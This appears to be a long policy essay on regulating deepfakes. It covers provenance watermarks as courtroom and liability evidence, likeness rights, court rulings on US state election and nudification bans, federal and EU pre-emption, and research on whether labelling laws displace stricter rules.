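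*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a case that illustrates the danger of requiring more proof that a recording is authentic. In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, but the police could not recover the recording device or establish the file's digital history. The Iowa Supreme Court held that the trial court had rightly admitted the video. The defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording.

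Iowa has its own rules of evidence, but the defence would probably have failed the first step of the federal draft for the same reason. But if missing metadata were enough to pass that step, prosecutors would have had to prove, without the video's history, that it was more likely than not authentic. The tattoo and the other details might have sufficed, but such a rule would put an extra burden on victims when an abuser had hidden or destroyed the device.

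It could also penalise people who protect their privacy. A journalist might switch off a new camera's hidden disclosure to protect a source, as California's law will allow. If courts treated that choice as suspicious, the option would be less useful to the people who most need it. Brinsa raises a related worry about whoever controls the records. A large company with a signed archive will often find it easier than an individual to prove that its recordings are genuine.

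Courts can reject unfounded claims of fakery without provenance records. The draft's explanatory note cites a federal appeals court that upheld the exclusion of a demonstration showing how easily people can fake text messages, because it had no connection to the messages in the case. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, reports that an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. A camera signature would help most when the challenger has some real evidence of fabrication and the judge needs a reason to prefer one side. Katz makes a good argument that signed records would help then, but cites no case in which one has.

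### Suing developers and distributors

The open letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) proposes holding the developers and distributors of deepfake tools responsible for harm. This could stop more misuse than suing users one at a time, because a developer can change a tool that thousands of people use. Liability would also give companies a reason to invest in safeguards even when no regulator is watching.

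A woman who sued an AI developer over a fake nude of her would have to show that the company's tool produced it. A surviving signature or watermark could make this much easier if she did not know who had made the picture. She would still need to show that the company was legally at fault, for example because it had ignored obvious ways of misusing the tool, and the mark would not show whether its safeguards were reasonable.

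Often she could identify the tool in other ways. The user might confess, or the police might find a receipt or browsing history. Grok posted its pictures from its own public account, so nobody suing its owner needed a watermark to show which system had made them. A regulator may not need to trace any particular image, because it can submit a test photograph and see whether the tool undresses the person, as researchers did when they tested compliance with the EU ban. Marks therefore matter most for victims of images whose makers are unknown, and less for public enforcement against a tool that anyone can test.

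Liability also gives companies a reason not to mark their output, because a victim might later use a durable watermark as evidence against them. Susser and colleagues expect providers to have little motivation to generate evidence that people used their tools to make content for other websites. A mandate can help by forcing all providers to produce that evidence, so that careful companies aren't put at a disadvantage. But the penalty for failing to mark must be larger than the expected cost of lawsuits. A large company that expected costly awards against it might prefer to pay California's comparatively small penalties.

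Distributors are a further problem because "distributor" could mean a platform that spreads the picture, a website that hosts the model, or an app store that offers the tool. A mark usually identifies the generator, but not the app store that supplied the software or the website that hosted the weights. If an unmarked picture came from an open-weight model, it may be impossible to tell from the picture even which version produced it, and the person who removed the watermarking code may be the only one who knows.

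### Rights over a face or voice

Likeness rights apply whether or not viewers believe a replica is real, so they are useful against a fake advertisement that exploits an actor's face, even if it is labelled. Tennessee's ELVIS Act has provided a right to sue over the misuse of AI replicas of voices and likenesses since July 2024. The federal NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide.

Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) describes the bill as the first federal right over such replicas and says it would make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work. The bill appears to have cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee that day. The summary of Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* doesn't name the bill, but describes one that would let people report deepfakes for removal. A few senators had free speech concerns, which they thought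 they could resolve before the full Senate voted. Both chambers still have to pass the bill before it can become law.

A mark could help an actor prove one part of a likeness claim. If the law covers only AI replicas, a defendant might say that a recording features a human impressionist, and a voice generator's watermark would be good evidence against that. But the actor must also show that the replica depicts her and that she did not authorise it. Viewers can often recognise her without a mark, and a contract is better evidence of permission. In small tests, audio watermarks survived ordinary changes to the recording poorly, so marks may be least reliable in disputes over cloned voices.

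According to Tech Times, the bill would also require platforms to monitor AI-generated likenesses, instead of waiting for requests to remove them. Marks could reduce the number of files that a platform has to examine closely. But the platform could not tell from a mark whether an actor had licensed a replica, unless the record also included reliable information about consent. Removing every marked replica would therefore harm legitimate work. Platforms would also miss replicas from tools that add no marks if they examined only marked ones.

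Another bill would make provenance part of the legal right. Starling Lab reports that the COPIED Act, which was pending in May 2026, would bar companies from training AI without consent on content that carries provenance information. Photographers who had signed their work could then have a stronger claim. Provenance and the law would clearly be complements here, because the prohibition would depend on the provenance record. However, the bill would protect creative work from use in training more directly than it would protect people from deepfakes. The gain is hypothetical until Congress passes the bill and courts apply it.

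### Measuring how much content is synthetic

Marks may be more useful for counting synthetic media than for judging individual files. Susser and colleagues propose bulk estimates, in which a service can correct for errors that would be unacceptable in a decision about one song. The service could use these estimates to change its recommendations or its payments to artists without accusing a particular musician of using AI.

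A music service can easily correct for its detector's mistakes if it knows how often they happen. If the detector flags a share q of all songs, catches a share s of watermarked songs and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of songs with a watermark is (q − f) / (s − f). Suppose a detector catches only 40% of watermarked songs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it flags 9% of a random sample of 10,000 songs, the estimated share with a watermark is 0.08 / 0.39, or about 20.5%. Sampling error would be only about 1.5 percentage points either way, even though the detector misses most watermarked songs.

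This estimate leaves out synthetic songs that never had a watermark. If 60% of synthetic songs have one, the true share is about 34%, and if 80% do, it is about 26%. A marking mandate would help by bringing the percentage of synthetic songs with a watermark closer to 100. Susser and colleagues expect content from self-hosted models to be a small part of the total, so persuading a few major providers to add watermarks might cover most synthetic content. To make the estimate, outsiders would also need a representative sample, which usually requires the platform's cooperation.

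Legislators could use such estimates to see where synthetic media is growing and whether a policy has changed the total. To learn whether a deepfake law works, they would also need people to classify a sample of the content, because harmless AI art could increase the total even as fraud fell. Watermarks could reduce this work by helping researchers find synthetic posts, but researchers would also have to sample unmarked posts or they would miss the most evasive deceivers.

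Susser and colleagues call their examples speculative, but they identify a real need at arXiv, a website for scientific papers, which stopped accepting some types of computer science paper because of a surge in AI-written submissions. arXiv had only rough judgements of that surge, and watermarks could have provided better figures. Estimating AI use from watermarks also works best when nobody is punished because of a watermark, since users then have little reason to remove it. If platforms use the same marks to choose posts for removal, more people will strip them, and the estimates will become less reliable.

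## Can deceptive deepfakes be banned, and can a labelling law block a ban?

American states can probably ban narrow kinds of deceptive deepfake, but federal judges have rejected several broad bans on deepfakes in elections. Two of those judges also rejected the large disclaimers that the laws required from satirists. A labelling law can block stricter state laws if Congress writes it to override them. A labelling law can also give a judge a reason to think a ban is unnecessary. In Europe, the AI Act leaves member states fairly free to punish people who spread harmful deepfakes, but less free to impose their own marking rules on AI companies.

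### California's two election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video. On 17 September he signed two laws against deceptive election content, and Kohls sued within minutes.

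One law, AB 2655, required large platforms to label some election deepfakes and to remove certain others within 72 hours of a report, as the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* explains. The second law, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed such content. It applied during the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. It covered realistic fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of election officials or voting machines that could undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue.

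Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that overrides inconsistent state laws and prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. A state that penalises a platform for leaving up a user's video is treating the platform as the video's publisher. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) therefore barred the state from enforcing any part of the law against X and the video site Rumble, the two platforms that had sued. Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the right to free speech.

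Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes, so a federal removal duty like the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act is easier to defend against a Section 230 challenge than a state's. Section 230 can also block a state's labelling duty, and the judgment blocked AB 2655's along with its removal duty. Platforms could try the same argument against California's requirement that they show provenance data from January 2027. That requirement is easier to defend than AB 2655's labelling duty, because the platform only passes on information already in the file and does not have to judge whether a user's post is deceptive.

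California appealed in September 2025. In a brief filed the following March, Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group, defended the Section 230 ruling and argued that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's history of the case lists no decision on the appeal.

### Why the ban on distributing deepfakes failed

AB 2839 failed under the First Amendment, which protects a good deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. States can punish defamation and fraud, but those offences normally require actual harm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) found that AB 2839 went much further, because it required only likely harm and let people other than the victim sue.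 The law also penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not equally false ones that helped, which Judge Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination.

A law that restricts speech because of its content has to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means of doing so. California met the first requirement. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, and mentioned the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire as a real example. But he thought the state had several less restrictive options:

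- enforcing existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright;
- limiting the ban to demonstrably false claims about matters such as when and where to vote;
- letting only candidates who had suffered harm sue; and
- relying on public education, fact-checking and crowdsourced corrections, such as Community Notes on X.

California had to show that these alternatives would fail, not just that a ban was easier. Its expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to answer. The challengers' expert replied that crowdsourced corrections were already working at scale. Mendez found the state's evidence insufficient.

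He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might turn voters against her or please her supporters, so its maker could not know in advance whether it was likely to harm her. When Mendez asked California's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

Mendez may have put too much trust in the alternatives. A defamation case can take years, and winning one after the election does not change the election result. Existing law was also not very effective against the New Hampshire calls. The FCC fined the consultant responsible $6 million, but a jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The evidence on corrections has also changed. A state defending a new ban could cite Clark and Lewandowsky, whose warnings left about half of a deepfake's influence intact, to argue that labels do not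 achieve the ban's purpose. The state would still have to explain why corrections that say what is false, or a narrower ban, would not be enough.

Under the least-restrictive-means test, labels can therefore affect whether a ban survives even without a pre-emption clause. If a state requires labels and says that they protect voters, a challenger can quote that statement against the state's ban. A legislature that wants both measures should put on record which deepfakes it expects labels to miss. A labelling law may add little to the danger, though, because challengers have been winning these cases without a provenance mandate to cite.

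### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii tried to combine a ban with a label. Its Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute a deceptive deepfake in an election advertisement, unless the advertisement carried a disclaimer. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the disclaimer had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text, and an edited video also had to cite its original sources. The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026) reports that a first offence carried a fine of up to $1,000 and 30 days in jail.

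On 30 January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also joined the California case. Her reasoning closely followed Mendez's. The state's expert agreed that education makes people better at recognising political deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that the First Amendment does not let a state restrict speech to save resources. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

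A third state lost in September 2026, when Judge Susan Watters held that Montana's law violated the First Amendment (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The Montana Legislature's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) restricts deepfakes in the 60 days before voting starts and sets disclosure requirements. The case concerned AI-generated mailers from a political action committee. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* reports that the state's commissioner of political practices planned to dismiss the complaints because he considered the mailers satire that needed no disclaimer. The committee's side answered that his decision covered three past complaints and would not protect future mailers. Satirists do have a problem if their freedom depends on whether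 an official recognizes their work as satire.

Minnesota's law is stricter than Hawaii's was because it contains no exception for labelled content. *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, from AI for Lawyers, describes it as a criminal ban on knowingly distributing deceptive synthetic media to influence voters within 90 days of an election. The law remains in force only because its challengers have lost on procedural grounds. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit refused in February 2026 to suspend it for Mary Franson, a state legislator who had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking. Kohls, the other challenger, also lost, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026).

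X brought a separate case. The trial judge put its constitutional claims on hold but let it argue that Section 230 overrides the law (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). She then denied X an early victory because it had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025). FindLaw adds that she thought X was unlikely to spread deepfakes with the reckless disregard the law punishes. None of these rulings decides whether Minnesota may ban deceptive election deepfakes.

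| Law | What it restricted | Effect of a label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Platforms that left up election deepfakes | Platforms had to label some content and remove the rest | Blocked for X and Rumble under Section 230, August 2025; California appealed |
| California AB 2839 | Distributing election deepfakes | Permitted satire and candidates' fakes of themselves | Blocked for the plaintiffs under the First Amendment, August 2025 |
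| Hawaii Act 191 | Deepfakes in election advertisements | Permitted any deepfake | Struck down under the First Amendment, January 2026 |
| Montana's election law | Deepfakes in the 60 days before voting | Disclosure requirements | Held to violate the First Amendment, September 2026 |
| Minnesota's election law | Distributing deepfakes to influence voters | None | In force; constitutionality undecided |

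Bans on sexual deepfakes are easier to defend. The Minnesota legislature passed a ban on nudification tools on 7 May 2026 by 197 votes to 1, and xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. A court refused to block it that month and again in September, partly because a company that feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) suggested that Minnesota had a stronger case than California because a ban on fake intimate images does not target political speech. The less restrictive alternatives are also much weaker here, because a correction does not undo the harm of a fake nude.

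### When a state can require a label

A rule that makes people say something can violate the First Amendment just as a ban can. How strictly courts review a required label depends mainly on who must display it and what kind of speech it applies to.

The lightest of the usual tests applies to commercial advertising. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states can require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. New York's requirement to disclose synthetic performers in advertisements probably falls under this test, since "this person is AI-generated" is a fact about the advertisement.

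Courts apply a stricter test, called exacting scrutiny, to campaign finance disclosures, such as a notice of who paid for an advertisement. The disclosure requirement must be substantially related to a sufficiently important public interest. California asked Mendez to apply this test to the disclaimers in AB 2839, but he applied strict scrutiny instead because satirists are engaged in creative expression. A separate California law requires candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in advertisements. It remained in place when Mendez first blocked AB 2839, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). That law should be easier to defend because it more closely resembles ordinary campaign disclosure.

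Courts reject even a true and uncontroversial label if it is too burdensome. Mendez cited an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court rejected a health warning that would have filled 20% of a soft drink advertisement. AB 2839's disclaimer would have covered the whole screen in many of the satirists' videos. California offered to drop the rule on letter size, but Mendez held that this was not enough, because the requirement would still have applied to satire while leaving more harmful, humourless fakes unlabelled, which made no sense if the purpose was to protect voters. His objection leaves open whether a state could require a modest label on all realistic deepfakes.

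Hidden marks should be easier to defend than any of these labels. They come from the company that sells the tool, record facts about how its product made a file, and do not interrupt a parody. A company could still object that the state is making it speak. xAI has raised a similar objection to another California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what data they used to train their models. A trial court refused to suspend that law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defence of it on appeal. If California wins, its provenance mandate will look safer too, though a ruling on training data would not settle whether that mandate is lawful.

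### Deceptive advertisements with a label

A law that bans only unlabelled deepfakes is in practice a labelling law. WashU Law's *Political Media* lists election laws on AI in many states, including Colorado, Florida and Idaho. Most such laws let a campaign use a deepfake if it adds the required disclaimer.

National campaigns have begun to publish labelled deepfakes of their opponents. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the committee that runs Senate Republicans' campaigns released a video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, but there was no footage of him saying them, so the committee generated some and put a small AI notice in the corner. In March 2026 it released a similar video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. An AI version of Talarico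 read out posts he had written, but it also made invented remarks approving of them.

Whether the notice would have made these videos lawful depends on the state. Minnesota's law makes no exception for labelled videos, so a notice would help only by making it harder to argue that a reasonable person would believe the footage was real. Hawaii's law allowed labelled videos, but a small label in the corner would not have met its rule on letter size. The video of Schumer quoted him accurately but misrepresented his expression and tone of voice, so a law against showing things that someone never said might not cover it.

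Complying with an election law also does not protect a campaign from other claims. A candidate could still sue for defamation if the advertisement made a false and damaging statement of fact. The label would then be evidence of what viewers understood, and a prominent label would help the campaign more.

A faint notice in a corner probably influences voters even less than the explicit warnings that Clark and Lewandowsky tested. But a court may reject a label large enough to change what viewers take away as too burdensome, at least on satire. If legislators shrink the label until a court would accept it, it may mostly serve to make the deepfake legal. A narrow ban avoids this problem because it does not depend on a label. Mendez and the law professor Eugene Volokh, whom he cites, both regard lies about voting procedures as the most promising subject for a narrow ban. A ban on such lies would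 cover a fake official announcing the wrong polling day, but neither of the Senate videos.

### Federal pre-emption in the United States

Even a ban that satisfies the First Amendment can fail if federal law overrides it. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. It also directed the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws and attach conditions to some broadband grants, and two federal agencies to consider whether their own powers could override state rules.

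The order threatened provenance mandates at least as directly as deepfake bans. The laws that the Commerce Department had to identify included those that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment. California's duty to embed disclosures is an obvious candidate, though the First Amendment argument against it is probably not strong. The order also asked for a proposal to Congress that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. A ban on AI-generated child abuse material would fit the child safety exception, but bans on election deepfakes and on sexual deepfakes of adults do not clearly fit any exception.

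Congress had already rejected a broader version. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senators discussed a five-year compromise that would have exempted laws on child abuse material and on people's likenesses, provided that those laws did not burden AI too heavily. The compromise collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Congressional leaders also left pre-emption out of the annual defence bill that December.

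In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal law that would let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud, and laws that protect children. It also proposed federal protection against unauthorised AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody and news. But the law would stop states from penalising AI developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models. Under this approach, a state could still prosecute a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague, but it might not be able to act against the company whose tool he used, which is the target of Minnesota's nudification ban. States kept legislating after the recommendations were published. Minnesota passed its ban in May, and California enacted SB 1000 in September.

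### A federal labelling law

Federal law can override state law in two ways. A statute may say explicitly which state laws it displaces. If it does not, a court may still find a conflict, either because nobody can comply with both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The main example of a labelling law blocking stricter rules is the federal law on cigarettes. In the 1960s Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets and barred states from imposing their own health-based requirements on advertising for properly labelled cigarettes. Massachusetts later restricted outdoor cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds. In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the federal law overrode those restrictions. States regained some of this power only when Congress amended the law in 2009. A labelling law can therefore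 displace a ban, but this one overrode state restrictions because Congress had included a clause barring them.

The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Brian Schatz, contains no such clause. It would require AI companies to put both a visible label and a machine-readable mark on realistic images, video and audio whose meaning AI has materially changed. Platforms with at least ten million monthly American users, or annual revenue above $1.5 billion, would have to identify marked content clearly and leave the marks intact. The bill would also prohibit falsifying the disclosures and selling tools designed to remove them, with damages of up to $25,000 per violation.

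Two provisions limit the bill's effect on state law. One lets the Federal Trade Commission approve technical standards and treats companies that follow them as compliant, but only with the bill's own labelling requirements, so a company could not use that status as a defence against a state's ban on nudification tools. The other provides that nothing in the subsection on enforcement by state officials prevents them from bringing cases in state courts under "any civil or criminal law of the State". This gives states limited protection, because it covers only that subsection. A sentence that applied to the whole act and expressly preserved stricter laws on synthetic media would protect them better.

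Without that sentence, a company could still argue that a state law conflicts with the act. The argument would be weak against most deepfake bans, because a person can label the deepfakes they make, as the federal act would require, and not distribute the ones a state bans. It would be somewhat stronger against a state marking rule that required a technical format incompatible with the federal standard. California's act probably avoids this problem, since it requires marks that work with recognised industry standards. It also does not forbid the visible labels that the federal bill would require, so companies could follow both.

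The bill would not remove the constitutional problem with labels. It covers only content that a reasonable person would believe was not made with generative AI, but it has no general exception for satire, so it could cover a convincing parody like the Harris video. The tool used to make the parody would then have to embed a conspicuous label, and the satirist might object that the label spoils the joke. The government could reply that the duty falls on the AI company and not on the satirist, unlike under the laws that failed in California and Hawaii.

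### Room for national laws in the European Union

EU regulations take precedence over conflicting national laws, and one purpose of the AI Act is to stop member states from fragmenting the market with their own rules. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to do so. On its own, this recital could be read as ruling out national deepfake bans.

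Under Article 50(6), the Act's transparency duties do not affect other transparency obligations that EU or national law places on *deployers*, who use AI systems. A member state could therefore require advertisers to label more of their synthetic images than the Act does. Article 50(6) does not mention national transparency duties for *providers*, who build the systems. A country that required every image generator sold there to use a special national watermark would have trouble justifying the requirement, because the Act already harmonises providers' duty to mark AI-generated content.

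The AI Act's recitals presuppose that national law may forbid some labelled deepfakes, and the EU's directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise certain sexual ones. A national law is least likely to be blocked by the Act if it punishes harmful conduct, such as publishing a realistic imitation of someone without consent, whatever software produced it. The more it restricts AI systems themselves, the more it overlaps with the Act. Denmark's government has proposed a right over digital imitations of oneself, which is among the safer approaches.

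Italy's AI law illustrates the difference. Member states must send the European Commission drafts of certain national rules on digital services and normally wait three months before adopting them. When Italy submitted its AI bill in 2024, the Commission objected to parts that duplicated or departed from the AI Act. The original bill would have required an "AI" sign on broadcasters' synthetic news and other informative content. The law Italy passed in September 2025 drops that requirement but makes causing someone unjust harm by spreading a deceptive AI-made imitation of them without their consent a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison.

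Member states have the least freedom in regulating platforms. The Digital Services Act already harmonises platforms' duties to deal with illegal content, so a country can decide that a particular deepfake is illegal, but can't easily add its own 48-hour deadline for removing it. In a case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought against Austria, the EU's Court of Justice also held in 2023 that a member state may not impose general duties on online services based in another member state. All three companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. A fixed removal deadline that binds them throughout the EU would therefore have to come from EU legislators.

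## Do labelling rules make stricter rules less likely?

Labelling rules have not stopped governments from passing stricter rules on sexual deepfakes. The EU, California, China and India have both kinds, and several of the stricter rules came first. It is more plausible that labelling rules displace stricter rules on deceptive political deepfakes, because a label seems to address the deception and many American states require only a label. In experiments on climate policy, offering people a mild remedy reduced their support for a strong one, but the effect may be weaker for deepfakes.

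### The displacement argument

A labelling rule costs companies little, so few of them fight it, and lawmakers can point to it as action against deepfakes. Voters and campaigners then feel less urgency, which can stop a ban or takedown duty from passing. This applies only where the legislature would have passed the stricter measure without the labelling rule.

Susser and colleagues warn that watermarks could make policymakers complacent. Because watermarks are easy to add and barely affect the quality of an AI product, policymakers can use them as a quick fix to show that they are responding. Watermarks may help people monitor the flow of synthetic media, but someone still has to decide how to regulate it.

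Nemecek and colleagues warn that watermarking could become "a symbolic substitute for the more demanding components of effective AI regulation". They explain that companies might prefer this outcome, since announcing a watermark can improve their reputation even if no outsider can check how well it works. A watermark that outsiders can verify is harder to provide, because a public detector helps people evade or forge the mark, while a restricted one needs a secure system for managing keys and access. A company that marks its output may also lose customers to competitors that don't. And companies hesitate to invest when a new government may scrap the rules, as President Trump did in 2025 with his predecessor's executive order on AI.

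OpenAI's handling of text fits this account. The company developed a text watermark but did not release it, and the one it introduced in 2026 works only in the EU or when a customer opts in. The EU requires marks on text but California does not, so OpenAI seems to have done little more than the law required.

Both papers present displacement as a risk, not as something that has already happened. Nemecek and colleagues worry mainly that weak marking will replace strong marking. They propose technical standards for watermarks, with independent audits and penalties. A country could adopt all of these and still allow nudification tools.

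### Why legislators like disclosure

Some legal scholars suspect the same of disclosure laws in general. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) summarises a book that Ben-Shahar wrote with Carl Schneider, a fellow law professor, about rules that make lenders, doctors and sellers give people information. Ben-Shahar argues that such rules appeal to every ideology because they promise to help people choose without restricting the choice, and that corporations would "rather disclose than be regulated". Legislatures therefore enact such rules unopposed, he says, although he thinks they almost never work. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) lists "driving out better regulation" among the harms of these rules.

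The Cato Institute's *Too Much Information*, a review of the book, argues that disclosure rules accumulate because lawmakers risk nothing by proposing more disclosure but look like enemies of the consumer if they propose less.

California's marking law fits much of this description. The state Senate passed SB 1000 33 to 1, and in June 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had no opposition on file. The law has expanded in most respects since 2024, though SB 1000 dropped the visible label.

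But stricter rules on sexual deepfakes can be just as popular. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2, and Minnesota's legislature passed its ban on nudification tools with a single vote against. With that much support, lawmakers have no need to settle for a labelling rule instead.

An essay in The Regulatory Review accepts that disclosure fails but argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider mistake a symptom for the underlying problem, which is society's failure to regulate markets. It calls disclosure a "fig leaf". If that is right, legislators who don't want to regulate would do nothing if they couldn't pass a disclosure law, and abolishing labels would leave people with neither labels nor stricter rules. Labels displace stricter rules only if at least some legislators would otherwise vote for those rules but feel that labels have made them unnecessary.

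The behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein explain how people could come to feel this way without anyone intending it. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), they distinguish remedies that try to change individuals' behaviour from those that change the system in which individuals act. They had long favoured the first kind, but now think this was a mistake, because the results were modest and the work led many researchers to frame social problems as problems of individual choice. According to The Communication Initiative's *The I-Frame and the S-Frame*, they also say that corporations have spent billions of dollars promoting individual remedies in the belief that these would fail.

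A visible label is an individual remedy, because it leaves each viewer to discount what she sees. A hidden mark can be part of a systemic remedy, for instance if a platform uses it to decide what to recommend. Ben-Shahar's criticism is also weaker for hidden marks. He argues that the experts who digest complex information for consumers don't need disclosure laws to do so, but a platform can't read a mark unless the generator added one. These general criticisms apply more strongly to mandates that depend more on viewers.

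### Companies that act before the law does

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a similar strategy in which companies act voluntarily. It starts from the fact that getting a law passed takes money and effort. If companies already do enough of what the law would require, the remaining gain is no longer worth the money and effort, and people don't pursue the law.

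The invented numbers used earlier for a takedown duty illustrate this. Suppose the duty would prevent 20 units of harm, and campaigning for it would cost the equivalent of 18. The campaigners go ahead, for a net gain of 2. Now suppose companies start marking their output, which prevents 5 units, and the two measures overlap, so together they would prevent 22. The duty would add only 17, which is less than the campaign costs, so the campaigners don't go ahead. They are better off, because they gain 5 units without campaigning instead of a net 2, and the companies are better off because they avoid the duty. Maxwell and colleagues likewise find conditions under which self-regulation benefits everyone once the costs of influencing policy are counted. In this example, though, a victim who would never have paid for the campaign is worse off, because 15 more units of harm occur than under the duty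 alone.

If the two measures are complements, marking instead gives campaigners more reason to fight for the duty. When both together would prevent 35 units, the duty adds 30. Marking should therefore discourage well-informed campaigners only when it partly duplicates the rules they want. Labels do very little against fake nudes, so campaigners against those should lose interest in stricter rules only if they overestimate labels.

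Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, which companies reduced when the threat of regulation was greater. The economists measured that threat by the membership of conservation groups. This is good evidence that companies restrain themselves to avoid laws, but weaker evidence that their restraint prevents those laws.

In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The AI industry does not have full participation, since Midjourney and xAI have not signed the European Code of Practice and nobody can sign for everyone who runs open-weight models at home.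 A legal mandate could reduce support for stricter rules more than a voluntary programme does, because the public may assume that everyone obeys it.

Dana and Nadler (2019) found an apparently opposite effect in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. In their two studies, news that companies had adopted practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry could raise public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics. The two findings are compatible because Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what the companies were already doing, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further. Voluntary watermarks may likewise increase support for a watermarking law but reduce support for a ban.

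### The carbon tax experiments

The most detailed experiments on displacement concern nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. Richard Thaler, the economist who did most to popularise nudges, doubted that anyone saw them as a replacement for stronger policies. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that Thaler had noticed a lack of evidence, and that two of the three had met people who did see nudges as a replacement. They therefore ran six experiments, published in 2019.

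The strong policy was usually a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions. The nudge enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants read about both policies and then imagined themselves as policymakers. In the first three experiments, some could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, everyone decided on both policies, and the researchers varied which came first.

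| Experiment | Support for the strong policy alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeated with a new sample | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, with a green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, with a retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, varying the order | 61% | 43% |
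| Expansion of social security, varying the order | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

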